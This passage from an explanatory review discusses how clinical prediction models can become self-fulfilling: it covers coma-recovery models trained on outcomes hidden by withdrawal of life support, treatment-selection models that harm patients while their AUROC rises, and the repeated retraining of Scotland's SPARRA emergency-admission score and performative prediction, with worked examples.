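The models' AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, while each varied by about 0.02 between test groups, so they give no reason to prefer any model. The last column ranges from about ten patients to more than 850. For 323 of the 1,650 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, which Schoeffer and colleagues call no chance, while at least one other predicted more than 10%.

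Counting across ten models somewhat overstates the disagreement, since a single crude method can put a patient on the list. Nearest-neighbour imputation accounts for much of it. For 202 patients, it predicted a chance of recovery above 10% while the model that assumes the withdrawals were right predicted 1% or less, and for 40 of them it predicted more than 50%. But the two most conventional methods also disagree. For 111 patients (6.7%), the model that drops the WLST patients predicted more than 10% while the model that assumes the withdrawals were right predicted 1% or less.

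Some of the gaps come from small technical choices. Suppose two experts see no chance of recovery and the third sees a "very small" one. If the top of each range is used, the average is 5% divided by three, or 1.7%, which puts the patient's label above the 1% threshold. Using the middle of the range, 3%, would bring the average down to exactly 1%, which is not above the threshold. Using the top of the range probably helps explain why the averaging model put only 7% of patients at or below 1%, although the experts unanimously chose 1% or less in more than a third of the cases they reviewed.

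The models differ in how they rank patients' prospects, not only in how high their predictions are overall. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. For one patient, the model that uses the highest expert estimate predicted a chance of recovery of over 70%, while the nearest-neighbour model predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the nearest-neighbour model gave the higher prediction.

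### Why validation cannot choose between the models

Developers normally choose between models by testing them on new cases. Here, only patients whose treatment continued have outcomes to test against, and all ten models were trained on the same labels for those patients. The models disagree about the patients without outcomes. A developer could score them against estimated outcomes, but would have to choose an estimation method, which would favor the model trained with that method. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because a larger hospital would also have more patients with missing outcomes.

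Schoeffer and colleagues call this situation label indeterminacy. It arises when some true labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves untestable assumptions or arbitrary choices, leaving no principled way to choose between them. They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of predictive multiplicity, in which several models fit the same correct labels equally well but make different predictions for individuals. With label indeterminacy, the models learn from different sets of labels, at most one of which can be right. Consistent with this, the ten models disagreed much more about the patients who died after WLST than about the others.

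*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Elmer also co-wrote, qualifies the finding of equal accuracy. It applies the ten methods again to 2,497 patients, 1,429 of them with unknown outcomes, using random forests and XGBoost, another tree-based algorithm. Besides the AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, it reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), where lower is better. On patients with known outcomes, the XGBoost model trained without the unknown cases scored 0.12, and the one trained as if none of those patients would have recovered scored 0.19, with almost the same AUROC. Ordinary validation can therefore find differences between these models if it includes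 a measure of the probabilities themselves.

Testing on known outcomes still can't identify the right model, because a model trained only on known outcomes will fit other known outcomes best. The same model's predictions for the unknown cases differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 40 percentage points, mostly because the predictions were much higher.

Agreement with the experts is also an unreliable measure of a model's accuracy. The model that assumes no recovery came closer to their estimates (14 points away on average) than the model trained on those estimates (16 points). Most of the expert estimates are close to zero, so a model can do well on this measure by predicting almost no chance of recovery for everyone. Shen, Huang and colleagues also built a neural network with a setting that controls how closely it follows the experts. At a strong setting, the average gap shrank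 from 41 points to 5 and the AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the Brier score on known outcomes worsened from 0.12 to 0.41. Because 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, predicting 68% for all of them would have scored 0.22. The network had matched the experts partly by giving low chances to people who woke up.

Shen, Huang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that developers have to settle openly, and do not claim to have solved label indeterminacy. The trade-off probably exists because the model had only basic early information, such as age, heart rhythm and the first neurological examination. Two patients can look identical in those data even when a later EEG shows that one is much worse off. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, and these data cannot show which explanation is right.

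Group outcomes may be partly knowable even though a single patient's unobserved outcome is not. In studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw support, no patient with two or more unfavourable signs made a good recovery. These results are outside evidence for labelling the clearest cases as failures to recover and leaving the rest blank, much as the methods based on unanimous low estimates do. However, the studies defined a good recovery as independence after six months, while Schoeffer and colleagues counted anyone who left hospital conscious.

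### Stopping the clock at withdrawal

Other researchers have tried to avoid inventing labels by using survival analysis, which models the time until an event. Suppose 100 patients have similar inputs to a model. Doctors withdraw life support from 60 of them. Of the other 40, 10 wake and 30 die of other causes. Counting the 60 as patients who failed to wake gives a 10% chance of waking. Treating their outcomes as unknown and relying on the other 40 gives 25%. The 10% estimate is right if none of the 60 could have woken, and the 25% estimate is right if they had the same prospects as the other 40.

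In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) compared these two approaches in 1,254 comatose patients from Pittsburgh and Alabama, 29% of whom woke. A logistic regression treated failure to wake after WLST as a real outcome. A Cox regression predicted the time until waking and censored patients at withdrawal, which means it counted them as "not yet awake" up to that moment and then dropped them from the analysis. A third model estimated each patient's probability of WLST.

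The Cox model had an AUROC of 0.93 in Pittsburgh and 0.83 in Alabama. The logistic model's results in the test data were nearly the same, so accuracy again gave no reason to choose between them. But the higher a patient's probability of WLST, the lower the logistic model's predicted chance of recovery was relative to the Cox model's. Elmer told the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *April Journal Club* (2023) that the difference was a few percent, which across all American patients could mean thousands of lives. That extrapolation is shaky because Elmer and colleagues had centred and rescaled the two sets of predictions to make them comparable. If both sets have the same average, lower predictions for some patients must be offset by higher predictions for others. The difference is in the direction one would expect from self-fulfilling prophecies, but the comparison doesn't show how far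 the logistic model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Unlike dropping patients, censoring keeps the information that a patient had not woken by the time of withdrawal. It mainly assumes that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, those who lost support would have gone on to wake at the same rate as those who kept it. If doctors withdrew support because of bad signs that are not in the data, the model will be too optimistic. Elmer acknowledged in the same talk that full censoring is probably too extreme, since doctors use a lot of medical knowledge when they decide to withdraw support. The article *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a compromise in which outcomes that earlier decisions influenced get less statistical weight. If each of the 60 patients counted as half a person, the estimate in the example would be 10 out of 70, or 14%. But an analyst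 could not tell from the data whether half is the right weight.

Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023), in *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, treated withdrawal as an event in its own right. Their model estimates the probability of three competing events, so called because whichever happens first prevents the others: waking, death from other causes, and WLST. Call the eventual probabilities F₁, F₂ and F₃. Doctors don't need a forecast of their own decision to withdraw support, so Shen, Elmer and Chen removed it by calculating

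P(wakes, given no withdrawal) = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂).

In the example, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25% again. The method also updates the prediction as new EEG data arrive and gives separate forecasts for the next 24, 48 and 72 hours.

The researchers tested their approach on 922 patients, of whom 271 woke, 189 died of other causes, 432 died after life support was withdrawn and 30 were still in a coma when the data ended. The best model was a classical one from 1999, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92. When the researchers censored withdrawals instead of modelling them as a third event, the AUROC for predictions 48 hours ahead fell slightly for the classical model and from about 0.89 to 0.82 for a neural network. However, they calculated these scores only for patients who had woken or died of other causes, which they acknowledge could bias the results. The scores show that information about withdrawals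 helps predict outcomes for patients who stayed on life support, but they don't measure whether the predictions are right for patients whose life support was withdrawn.

The formula describes patients whose support doctors happened to continue. A family wants to know what would happen if doctors continued it for this patient, which in the notation of causal inference is

P(wakes | X, do(continue support)).

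The two are equal only if doctors' decisions don't depend on anything relevant that is missing from X. Shen, Elmer and Chen give an extreme example of what happens when they do. If doctors could identify exactly which patients would never wake, and withdrew support from all of them, every remaining patient would wake. The formula would then give every patient a 100% chance of waking, including those who never would.

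As an alternative, *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* proposes F₁ + α × F₃, where α is the share of patients withdrawn from life support who would otherwise have woken. In the example, the chance of waking is 10% if α is 0, 25% if α is 0.25 and 70% if α is 1. The paper says α cannot be estimated in practice and suggests trying several values. This makes the unknown quantity explicit. But a single α for all patients is hard to defend, because the share who could have recovered seems to be near zero for patients with several unfavourable signs and may be substantial for the rest.

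### Predicting something that can be observed

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that developers should consider predicting something else, because better estimates of the missing labels will not solve the problem. A model could show a doctor how experts assessed similar patients in the past, or whether those experts tended to agree. Developers can check these predictions because the experts' assessments exist for every case they reviewed. A forecast of disagreement might prompt a doctor to wait or ask for a second opinion.

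*EEG-Based Brain Age Estimation in Post-Cardiac Arrest Coma*, a master's thesis from Göttingen (Kettenbeil, 2026), replaced the outcome label entirely and trained models to estimate a patient's age from the EEG. Withdrawing treatment doesn't change a patient's age, so it can't contaminate this label. Kettenbeil hoped that the gap between estimated and actual age, relative to other coma patients, would indicate how badly the brain was injured.

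With usable recordings from 604 patients, the models failed to predict age from EEG, giving almost everyone the average age and missing by about 12 years on average. They also couldn't reliably identify patients' sex, which the thesis used to check whether such traits were detectable at all. Kettenbeil attributes these failures to the injury and the sedatives, which seem to mask the signs of age normally present in the EEG. The gap between predicted and actual age was associated with recovery among the 162 survivors, but not clearly in the whole group, and restricting the analysis to survivors brings back the selection that the method was meant to avoid. Even if the models had predicted age well, researchers would still need to compare the gap with outcomes to learn whether it relates to a patient's prospects, and most outcomes are missing.

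One objection to changing the target is that doctors and families still need some estimate of the chance of recovery to decide about life support. A doctor who learns that experts were pessimistic about similar patients will probably treat that as a prognosis, even though the experts formed their judgement in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues recognize part of this danger and ask developers to explain clearly how the predicted quantity differs from the one that matters. Elmer, one of Schoeffer's two co-authors, argued in his 2023 talk that researchers can't give up on learning from hospital records and should take precautions instead.

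They also suggest showing how much a patient's prediction depends on how the developer handled the missing labels, which partly meets the objection. Every method gives nearly the same answer for some patients. But for a patient among the 323, a doctor would learn that the estimate is below 1% under one set of assumptions and above 10% under another, which makes the model a poor basis for withdrawing support.

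## A treatment-selection model that harms patients and stays accurate

The coma-recovery models were hard to compare because most of the outcomes were missing, but a model can also mislead a hospital that knows every patient's outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens if doctors use a model's predicted outcomes to decide which patients to treat, a common use of prediction. They relied on proofs about a deliberately simplified hospital and some simulations, without patient data.

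As in the ECMO example, doctors may reserve a treatment for patients with the best prospects when it is scarce or hard on patients. In small-cell lung cancer, the 1987 Manchester score is one of several scores meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The paper's medical example is a hypothetical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts from tumour growth rate whether a patient will be alive in six months. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival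 for patients who have them, and the centre stops treating those patients.

But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy does not prolong survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. The centre has therefore withdrawn the treatment from the only patients whose lives it was prolonging, and still gives it to patients who get only side effects from it. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

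The model was accurate for past patients, since those with fast-growing tumours did die sooner even with radiotherapy. But the centre needed to know how much radiotherapy helped each group, and it could not learn this from records of patients who had all received it.

### When the harm is certain and the AUROC rises

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, and one characteristic X that divides patients into two groups. Y is 1 if the patient survives. Y₁ is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, so one of the two is always counterfactual. Under the past policy, π₀, doctors treated everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat a patient only if the model's prediction is above a threshold that lies between the two groups' predictions. The mix of patients stays the same.

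One group is therefore treated as before, and only the other group's outcomes can change. The paper defines two terms for this setting:

- Using the model is harmful if a group's chance of survival is lower under the new policy than under the old one.
- The model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC under the new policy is at least as high as it was under the old one.

The second definition requires only that the model's ranking not get worse, so it also covers models that help patients and models that change nothing. It differs from the usual definition, which requires the prediction to cause the outcome.

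The main theorem combines two results. First, if doctors treat the group with the better predicted survival, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUROC cannot fall. Second, withdrawing a treatment from a group harms that group exactly when the treatment was helping it. So if a hospital used to treat everyone and now withdraws an effective treatment from the patients with lower predicted survival, the change always harms those patients and always raises the AUROC.

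The AUROC rises because it measures only ranking, and the patients who lose the treatment already ranked lowest for predicted survival. When more of them die, the ranking fits the outcomes better.

### Two groups of 100 patients

As an illustration, groups A and B each have 100 patients, all treated at first. Treatment raises survival from 10% to 30% in group A and from 50% to 70% in group B. The model correctly predicts 30% and 70% survival, and doctors respond by withholding treatment from group A.

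Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a score takes only two values, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who belong to group B, and specificity is the share of deaths that occur in group A.

| | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
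| Share of all survivors who are in group B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Share of all deaths that are in group A | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The treatment had raised survival by 20 percentage points in both groups, so losing it would harm group A as much as group B.

A developer who retrains the model on the new records will find that group A has a 10% chance of survival. That seems a better reason to withhold treatment than the original 30%, and a doctor who doubted the policy might now accept it. Naive updating leaves out the evidence against the policy, which is in the old records from when group A was treated and 30 of its patients lived.

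The treatment in this example is strong. If it only doubled the odds of survival (survivors divided by deaths), group A's survival would fall from 30% to about 18% and the AUROC would rise to about 0.77. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of more moderate treatment effects, keeping those in which the treatment helped on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme effects or large differences in benefit between the groups. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

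The theorem holds regardless of the model's initial accuracy. A model that had the two groups the wrong way round would lead doctors to withhold treatment from group B, whose survival would fall to 50%. Its AUROC would rise too, from 0.30 to about 0.40. Good results in earlier validation studies, even at other hospitals, therefore do not rule out this kind of harm.

### Calibration before and after

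Unlike a ranking check, a calibration check would reveal that something had changed in the two-group example, because the original model predicts 30% survival for group A and the hospital then observes 10%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than ranking.

Their second theorem concerns a model that is well calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start acting on it. They conclude that such a model is no use for treatment decisions. The proof is short. Let π(x) be 1 if a policy treats patients with characteristic x and 0 if it doesn't. The change in a group's survival is then

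[π_new(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)],

which is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. For group A this is −1 × 0.20, a fall of 20 points. A model that is calibrated on the old data predicts the old survival rate in each group, and one that is calibrated on the new data predicts the new rate. If the same predictions fit both, survival has not changed, so one of the two factors must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

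The proof requires the mix of patients to stay the same and the model to give the two groups different predictions. Real scores combine many characteristics, so patients with the same score can differ greatly. If a new treatment raised survival from 50% to 60% in half of the patients with a given score and lowered it to 40% in the other half, the model would remain calibrated although many patients' outcomes had changed. The model could also stay calibrated by coincidence, if general care improved just enough to offset the harm from withdrawing a treatment.

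"No use" is also too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated. But those patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the reason for using a model. The published paper's highlights make a weaker claim than its abstract, only that such models "may be useless".

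The retrained model in the two-group example shows why stable calibration is not reassuring. It predicts 10% for group A and 70% for group B, doctors keep treating only group B, and the predictions stay accurate. The theorem correctly implies that this second model has changed nothing. The model also doesn't count as harmful under the paper's definition, which compares survival with that under the immediately preceding policy, because that policy already excluded group A. But out of every 100 patients, 20 who would have lived under the original policy still die.

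### Accuracy can mislead in both directions

With the same two groups, a model can also help patients while its AUROC falls. If doctors had treated no one at first, 10% of group A and 50% of group B would have survived. If a hospital then used the model to treat only the high-risk patients, group A, their survival would rise to 30%. Because the two groups' survival rates would then be closer, the AUROC would drop from 0.74 to 0.60. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating".

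With two possible past policies and two possible new ones, there are four combinations:

| Past policy | New policy | AUROC | Survivors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only B | 0.70 to 0.81 | 100 to 80 |
| Treat no one | Treat only B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 60 to 80 |
| Treat everyone | Treat only A | 0.70 to 0.60 | 100 to 80 |
| Treat no one | Treat only A | 0.74 to 0.60 | 60 to 80 |

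In the first two rows, both hospitals end up with group A untreated, group B treated and an AUROC of 0.81. The records gathered after the model went into use would be identical, yet the model caused 20 deaths in one hospital and prevented 20 in the other. An analyst can't tell the two hospitals apart from those records without also knowing what doctors did before the model.

A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUROC fell below 0.65 would keep the harmful model in the first row and discard the helpful one in the last. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, raised the same concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, published in April 2025.

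Calibration is more informative than the AUROC here because the original model's predictions are the old survival rates, so comparing them with new outcomes shows how survival has changed since the model was introduced. If the model predicted 30% survival and only 10% of patients survive, that is a warning that patients may be being harmed. The usual response is to treat the mismatch as a technical fault and recalibrate the model, which removes the warning. As in any before-and-after study, changes in other treatments or the general trend in outcomes may also contribute to the difference.

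According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI calls for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance. The US Food and Drug Administration also lets developers describe certain future updates when they first apply for approval, so they don't have to apply again for each one. If the plan for those updates relies on accuracy, a developer could follow it exactly and still release the retrained model from the two-group example.

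### How far the theorems reach

In practice, most scores take many values, doctors do not always follow them, and few hospitals have treated all of their patients alike in the past. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work, along with harm to groups that the model's inputs do not identify. They have not proved a similar result for scores with many values, but one probably often holds, since withholding an effective treatment from everyone below a threshold worsens the outcomes of patients who already rank low. They also study a single deployment, while Liley and colleagues examine what happens when each new score replaces the last.

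The past policy can be difficult to know. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, gave the Science Media Centre an invented example of a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Places in intensive rehabilitation are limited, so doctors use the tool to give them mainly to the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions. The tool is harmful in the paper's sense if these patients now get less care than they would have before it was introduced. If nobody had intensive rehabilitation before and the others' care stayed the same, the tool has only helped, even if the places would have done more good for the patients who went without.

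It is also unclear how often such harm occurs. Simpson said in 2025 that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use AI models of this type widely, and the paper documents no real hospital where one harmed patients. The paper's table of harmful and beneficial cases is meant for checking models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation, and the paper advises against relying on the table for new models.

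Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend evaluating new models by measuring patient outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional trials too slow and too rigid for models that keep changing. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to avoid a new trial for every update, which is to estimate a range for the new model's effect from an earlier trial. However, the method assumes that predictions do not influence the true label. That can be reasonable for a diagnosis, which a doctor can confirm later, but it fails when the label is survival and the prediction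 determines who gets treated.

*From algorithms to action* (2022), an earlier paper led by van Amsterdam, recommends a different kind of model, one that predicts each patient's outcome under each available treatment. Such a model would give group A a 30% chance of survival with treatment and 10% without it, so a doctor would see that withholding treatment lowers the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. But the developer could not estimate the 10% from the hospital's original records, because every patient in them had been treated. That estimate would require a trial, or records from somewhere that left comparable patients untreated.

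## An emergency-admission risk score replaced again and again

Liley and colleagues worked out what happens when a model is naively updated many times. Their main example is the risk score for emergency hospital admission. Doctors receive the score and can change a patient's drugs in response.

### An English example and a Scottish score

All six researchers also helped to develop SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), the score that Scotland's health service uses for this purpose. The worked example in their 2021 paper, however, uses a model that Rahimian and colleagues published in 2018 for England. Doctors there did not commonly use that model, so it had not influenced the data it was trained on. The yearly replacements in the example are hypothetical.

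Scotland has had SPARRA, a risk score for emergency hospital admission, since 2006. Statisticians fitted the third version in 2012 and never refitted it, so a patient's score changes as new records come in but the formula does not. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports that Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for about 80% of the population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores, and at one time they had an incentive to review patients who scored between 40 and 60 out of 99.

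In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted version 4 to records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see version 3 scores. They acknowledge that they cannot observe how the medical system would behave without version 3. This was less of a problem when version 3 was developed, because the versions before it covered less than 30% of the population.

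Scotland has therefore replaced the score once with a model trained on possibly contaminated labels, but it has no history of repeated naive updating. Nobody has measured how many admissions GPs prevented because of version 3. Where versions 3 and 4 differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4 matched the recorded outcomes better. But those outcomes come from years when GPs could act on version 3, so the comparison cannot show which version better estimates the risk patients would have faced if GPs had not had the score.

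### One year in the model

In the hypothetical example, analysts compute everyone's score in January and send it to GPs, who may act on it before February. Admissions from February to November supply the outcome labels. In December the analysts fit a new score, which replaces the old one the following January. Liley and colleagues call each yearly cycle an epoch, and epoch 0 is the year before any score exists.

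They divide the facts about a patient into three groups:

- Fixed features are in the score, but doctors cannot change them within the year. Age is one.
- Changeable features are in the score and doctors can alter them, as with the patient's current drugs.
- Hidden features, such as blood pressure in this example, are missing from the score but affect the risk, and doctors may treat them.

The analysts see the fixed and changeable features as they were before the doctors acted, and the outcomes afterwards, but not what the doctors changed in between.

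Let f be the probability of admission given a patient's features after any action, and let g be the doctors' response, which turns a score and a feature into the feature's new value. For patients with fixed features s, changeable features a and hidden features l, the first two scores are

r₀ = E[f(s, a, l)]

r₁ = E[f(s, g(r₀, a), g(r₀, l))].

The average is over the hidden features of patients who look the same to the analysts. Every later score follows in the same way from the one before it, so the whole process reduces to a recursion:

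rₙ₊₁ = h(rₙ).

Each kind of patient has its own function h, which covers everything that happens between two scores: doctors read the old score and act, patients' risks change, and analysts fit the new score to the results.

Liley and colleagues assume that doctors respond to a given score in the same way every year, that nothing else about the population or its diseases changes, and that either last year's treatment has worn off or this year's patients are new. They also assume that analysts can estimate the current risk perfectly from the latest year's data alone. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they rule out drift and estimation error as explanations for any failure.

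### Why the next score moves the other way

A higher score prompts more action, which lowers risk under the model's assumptions. A higher score this year therefore means fewer admissions and a lower score next year, so the graph of h slopes downward. If h is also continuous, its graph crosses the line where both years' scores are equal at exactly one point, and retraining leaves the score at that point unchanged.

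The steepness of h determines whether the scores settle at the crossing point. Suppose this year's score is 0.10 above it. If h has a slope of −0.5, next year's score is 0.05 below, the following one is 0.025 above, and the scores settle. If the slope at the crossing point is steeper than −1, each small error produces a larger one on the other side. The theorem in the 2021 paper shows that the scores then tend towards a permanent alternation between two values, unless they start exactly at the crossing point. It also shows that the scores settle if the slope stays shallower than −1 throughout a range they never leave.

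The slope combines how much doctors change a patient's features when the score changes slightly with how much the risk changes when those features do. Successive scores are therefore less stable when doctors respond strongly to the score and have an effective treatment. In one of the paper's simulations, doctors follow the same policy throughout, but scores settle for some combinations of features and keep swinging for others.

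### Scores that settle

Take patients whose risk without the model is 0.60, and suppose that doctors remove a share of this risk equal to half the score they see. Then

h(r) = 0.60 × (1 − r/2).

| Year | Score doctors see | Share of risk removed | Admissions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 600 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 30% | 420 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 21% | 474 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 23.7% | 458 |
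| Much later | 0.46 | 23% | 462 |

The slope is −0.3, so each error is 30% as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction. The crossing point is where r = 0.60 − 0.30r, so r = 0.60/1.30, or about 0.46.

This score would pass any calibration check, since it predicts 46% and 46% of the patients go to hospital. But the risk without the model is still 60%. The 46% is the risk after doctors have responded to a score of 46%, and a doctor who takes it for the risk under usual care will do too little. If the service had kept the first score, 42 fewer patients per 1,000 would go to hospital each year. (Doctors would also have to do more for these patients, perhaps at the expense of others.)

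Liley and colleagues also show that a settled score can lead doctors to distribute a fixed amount of effort badly. In their example, half the patients have a 27% risk and half have a 73% risk. The scores settle at 23% and 63%, doctors respond to both, and 42.8% of all patients are admitted. Scoring the low-risk half 0 and the high-risk half 1 would be inaccurate for every patient, but it would reduce admissions slightly, to 42.3%, with the same total effort.

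### Scores that alternate

Suppose doctors treat these patients only if the score is above 0.30, and treatment cuts the risk from 0.60 to 0.20. The first score is 0.60, so doctors treat everyone and 200 patients in 1,000 are admitted. The analysts then fit a new score to these outcomes and get 0.20. Doctors stop treating, 600 patients in 1,000 are admitted, and the next score is 0.60 again.

Every second cohort goes untreated. Admissions average 400 per 1,000 patients, twice as many as if the service had kept the first score. Each score's predictions are wrong for the year in which doctors use it, although they exactly match the year that supplied its data.

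This threshold rule illustrates the oscillation but lies outside the theorem, which requires h to be smooth. Here h jumps from 0.60 to 0.20 and never crosses the line at all, so there is no score at which the process could rest. The 2021 paper gives a smooth example, for patients with a risk of 50% without the model:

h(r) = 1 / (1 + (1 + r)⁸).

The scores start at 0.50, move to 0.04, 0.43 and 0.06, and eventually alternate between about 0.09 and 0.33. Doctors in this example change the patient's features only modestly, but the risk is very sensitive to that change.

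Real practice probably lies between a sharp threshold and a gentle response, because a guideline may set one threshold but doctors follow it unevenly. If doctors' personal thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of patients treated at each score would equal that score, h would become 0.60 − 0.40r, and the scores would settle at about 0.43.

Using older records would also help. Liley and colleagues leave the general effect of pooling several years of data as an open problem, but it can be worked out for the threshold example. If the analysts average all the years so far, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, then 0.33, then 0.30, and doctors stop treating for a year. Admissions rise, the average goes back above the threshold, and treatment resumes, so one cohort in four goes untreated instead of one in two.

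### A better method that seems to do worse

Health services often replace a score because someone has developed a better statistical method. Liley and colleagues simulated this case. The old method split patients into two groups and gave everyone in a group the same predicted risk. The new method was logistic regression, which matched the mathematical form of the true risks. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true risk.

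| Method and training data | Compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Crude method, before any score was in use | Risk without the model | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression, before any score was in use | Risk without the model | 0.056 |
| Logistic regression, after doctors acted on the crude score | Risk with the crude score in use | 0.197 |
| Logistic regression, after doctors acted on the crude score | Risk without the model | 0.215 |

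On clean data, the new method has less than half the error of the old one. If the service fits the new method to data collected after the crude score went into use, its error is larger than the old method's error on clean data, whichever risk the analysts compare it with. Doctors treated the two groups differently, so the risks jump suddenly at the boundary between the groups, and logistic regression cannot reproduce that jump. Managers who saw only the first and third rows might reject the better method and keep the crude one.

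The simulated treatment is drastic, shifting one of the patient's two features by well over a standard deviation, enough to make the formerly high-risk group safer than the other. Milder treatment would do less damage, and the accuracy hospitals actually lose by retraining has to be measured. Liley and colleagues advise managers to fit both methods to the same year's data before blaming the new method. This separates the effect of the method from that of the doctors' actions, although both models would still learn from contaminated labels.

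### Stable models and good models

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) studied the same loop more generally in *Performative Prediction*, a title that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reused for their later paper. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The theory covers any model fitted by minimising a loss, a measure of prediction error, and does not assume that people act to prevent the outcome.

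Let D(θ) be the data that arise while model θ is in use. Repeated retraining, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation, chooses each new model to minimise average loss on D(current model). A model is performatively stable if it minimises average loss on the data that arise from its own use, so that retraining returns the same model. The settled score of 0.46 is stable in this sense.

Retraining is certain to reach a stable model if

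ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if this number is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

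The two numerical examples fit this rule. With squared error as the loss and a single number as the model, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the first example, changing the score by 0.10 changes the risk by 0.03, so ε is 0.3 and retraining converges. With the threshold rule, moving the score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the risk by 0.40. An arbitrarily small change in the score can cause the same jump, so no finite ε is large enough. The 2020 paper includes another threshold example, in which the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

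A stable model can still have a higher average loss than another model when each is tested on the data it brings about. The model with the lowest such loss is called performatively optimal. Suppose there are two equally common groups with baseline risks of 70% and 30%, and for every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual risk moves 2 points in the same direction. Under the paper's formulas, the stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions are correct. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual risks become 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because they move the actual risks further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

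If the outcome is emergency admission, this "optimal" model leads to more emergency admissions among high-risk patients than the stable one does. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and a health service would have to include patients' outcomes in the loss for it to also mean better for patients.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two can also be far apart, and develops methods that search for the optimal model directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) again stresses that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

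The 2020 paper presents retraining as a natural way to reach an equilibrium. Liley and colleagues are less enthusiastic about it, though they accept that doctors will trust a score more if it doesn't change without reason. They consider naive updating appropriate when nobody acts on the score, or when its owners want only an accurate forecast of what will happen with the score in use. A hospital may want such a forecast to plan its beds, but it isn't what a doctor wants when deciding whom to help.

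### Withholding some patients' scores

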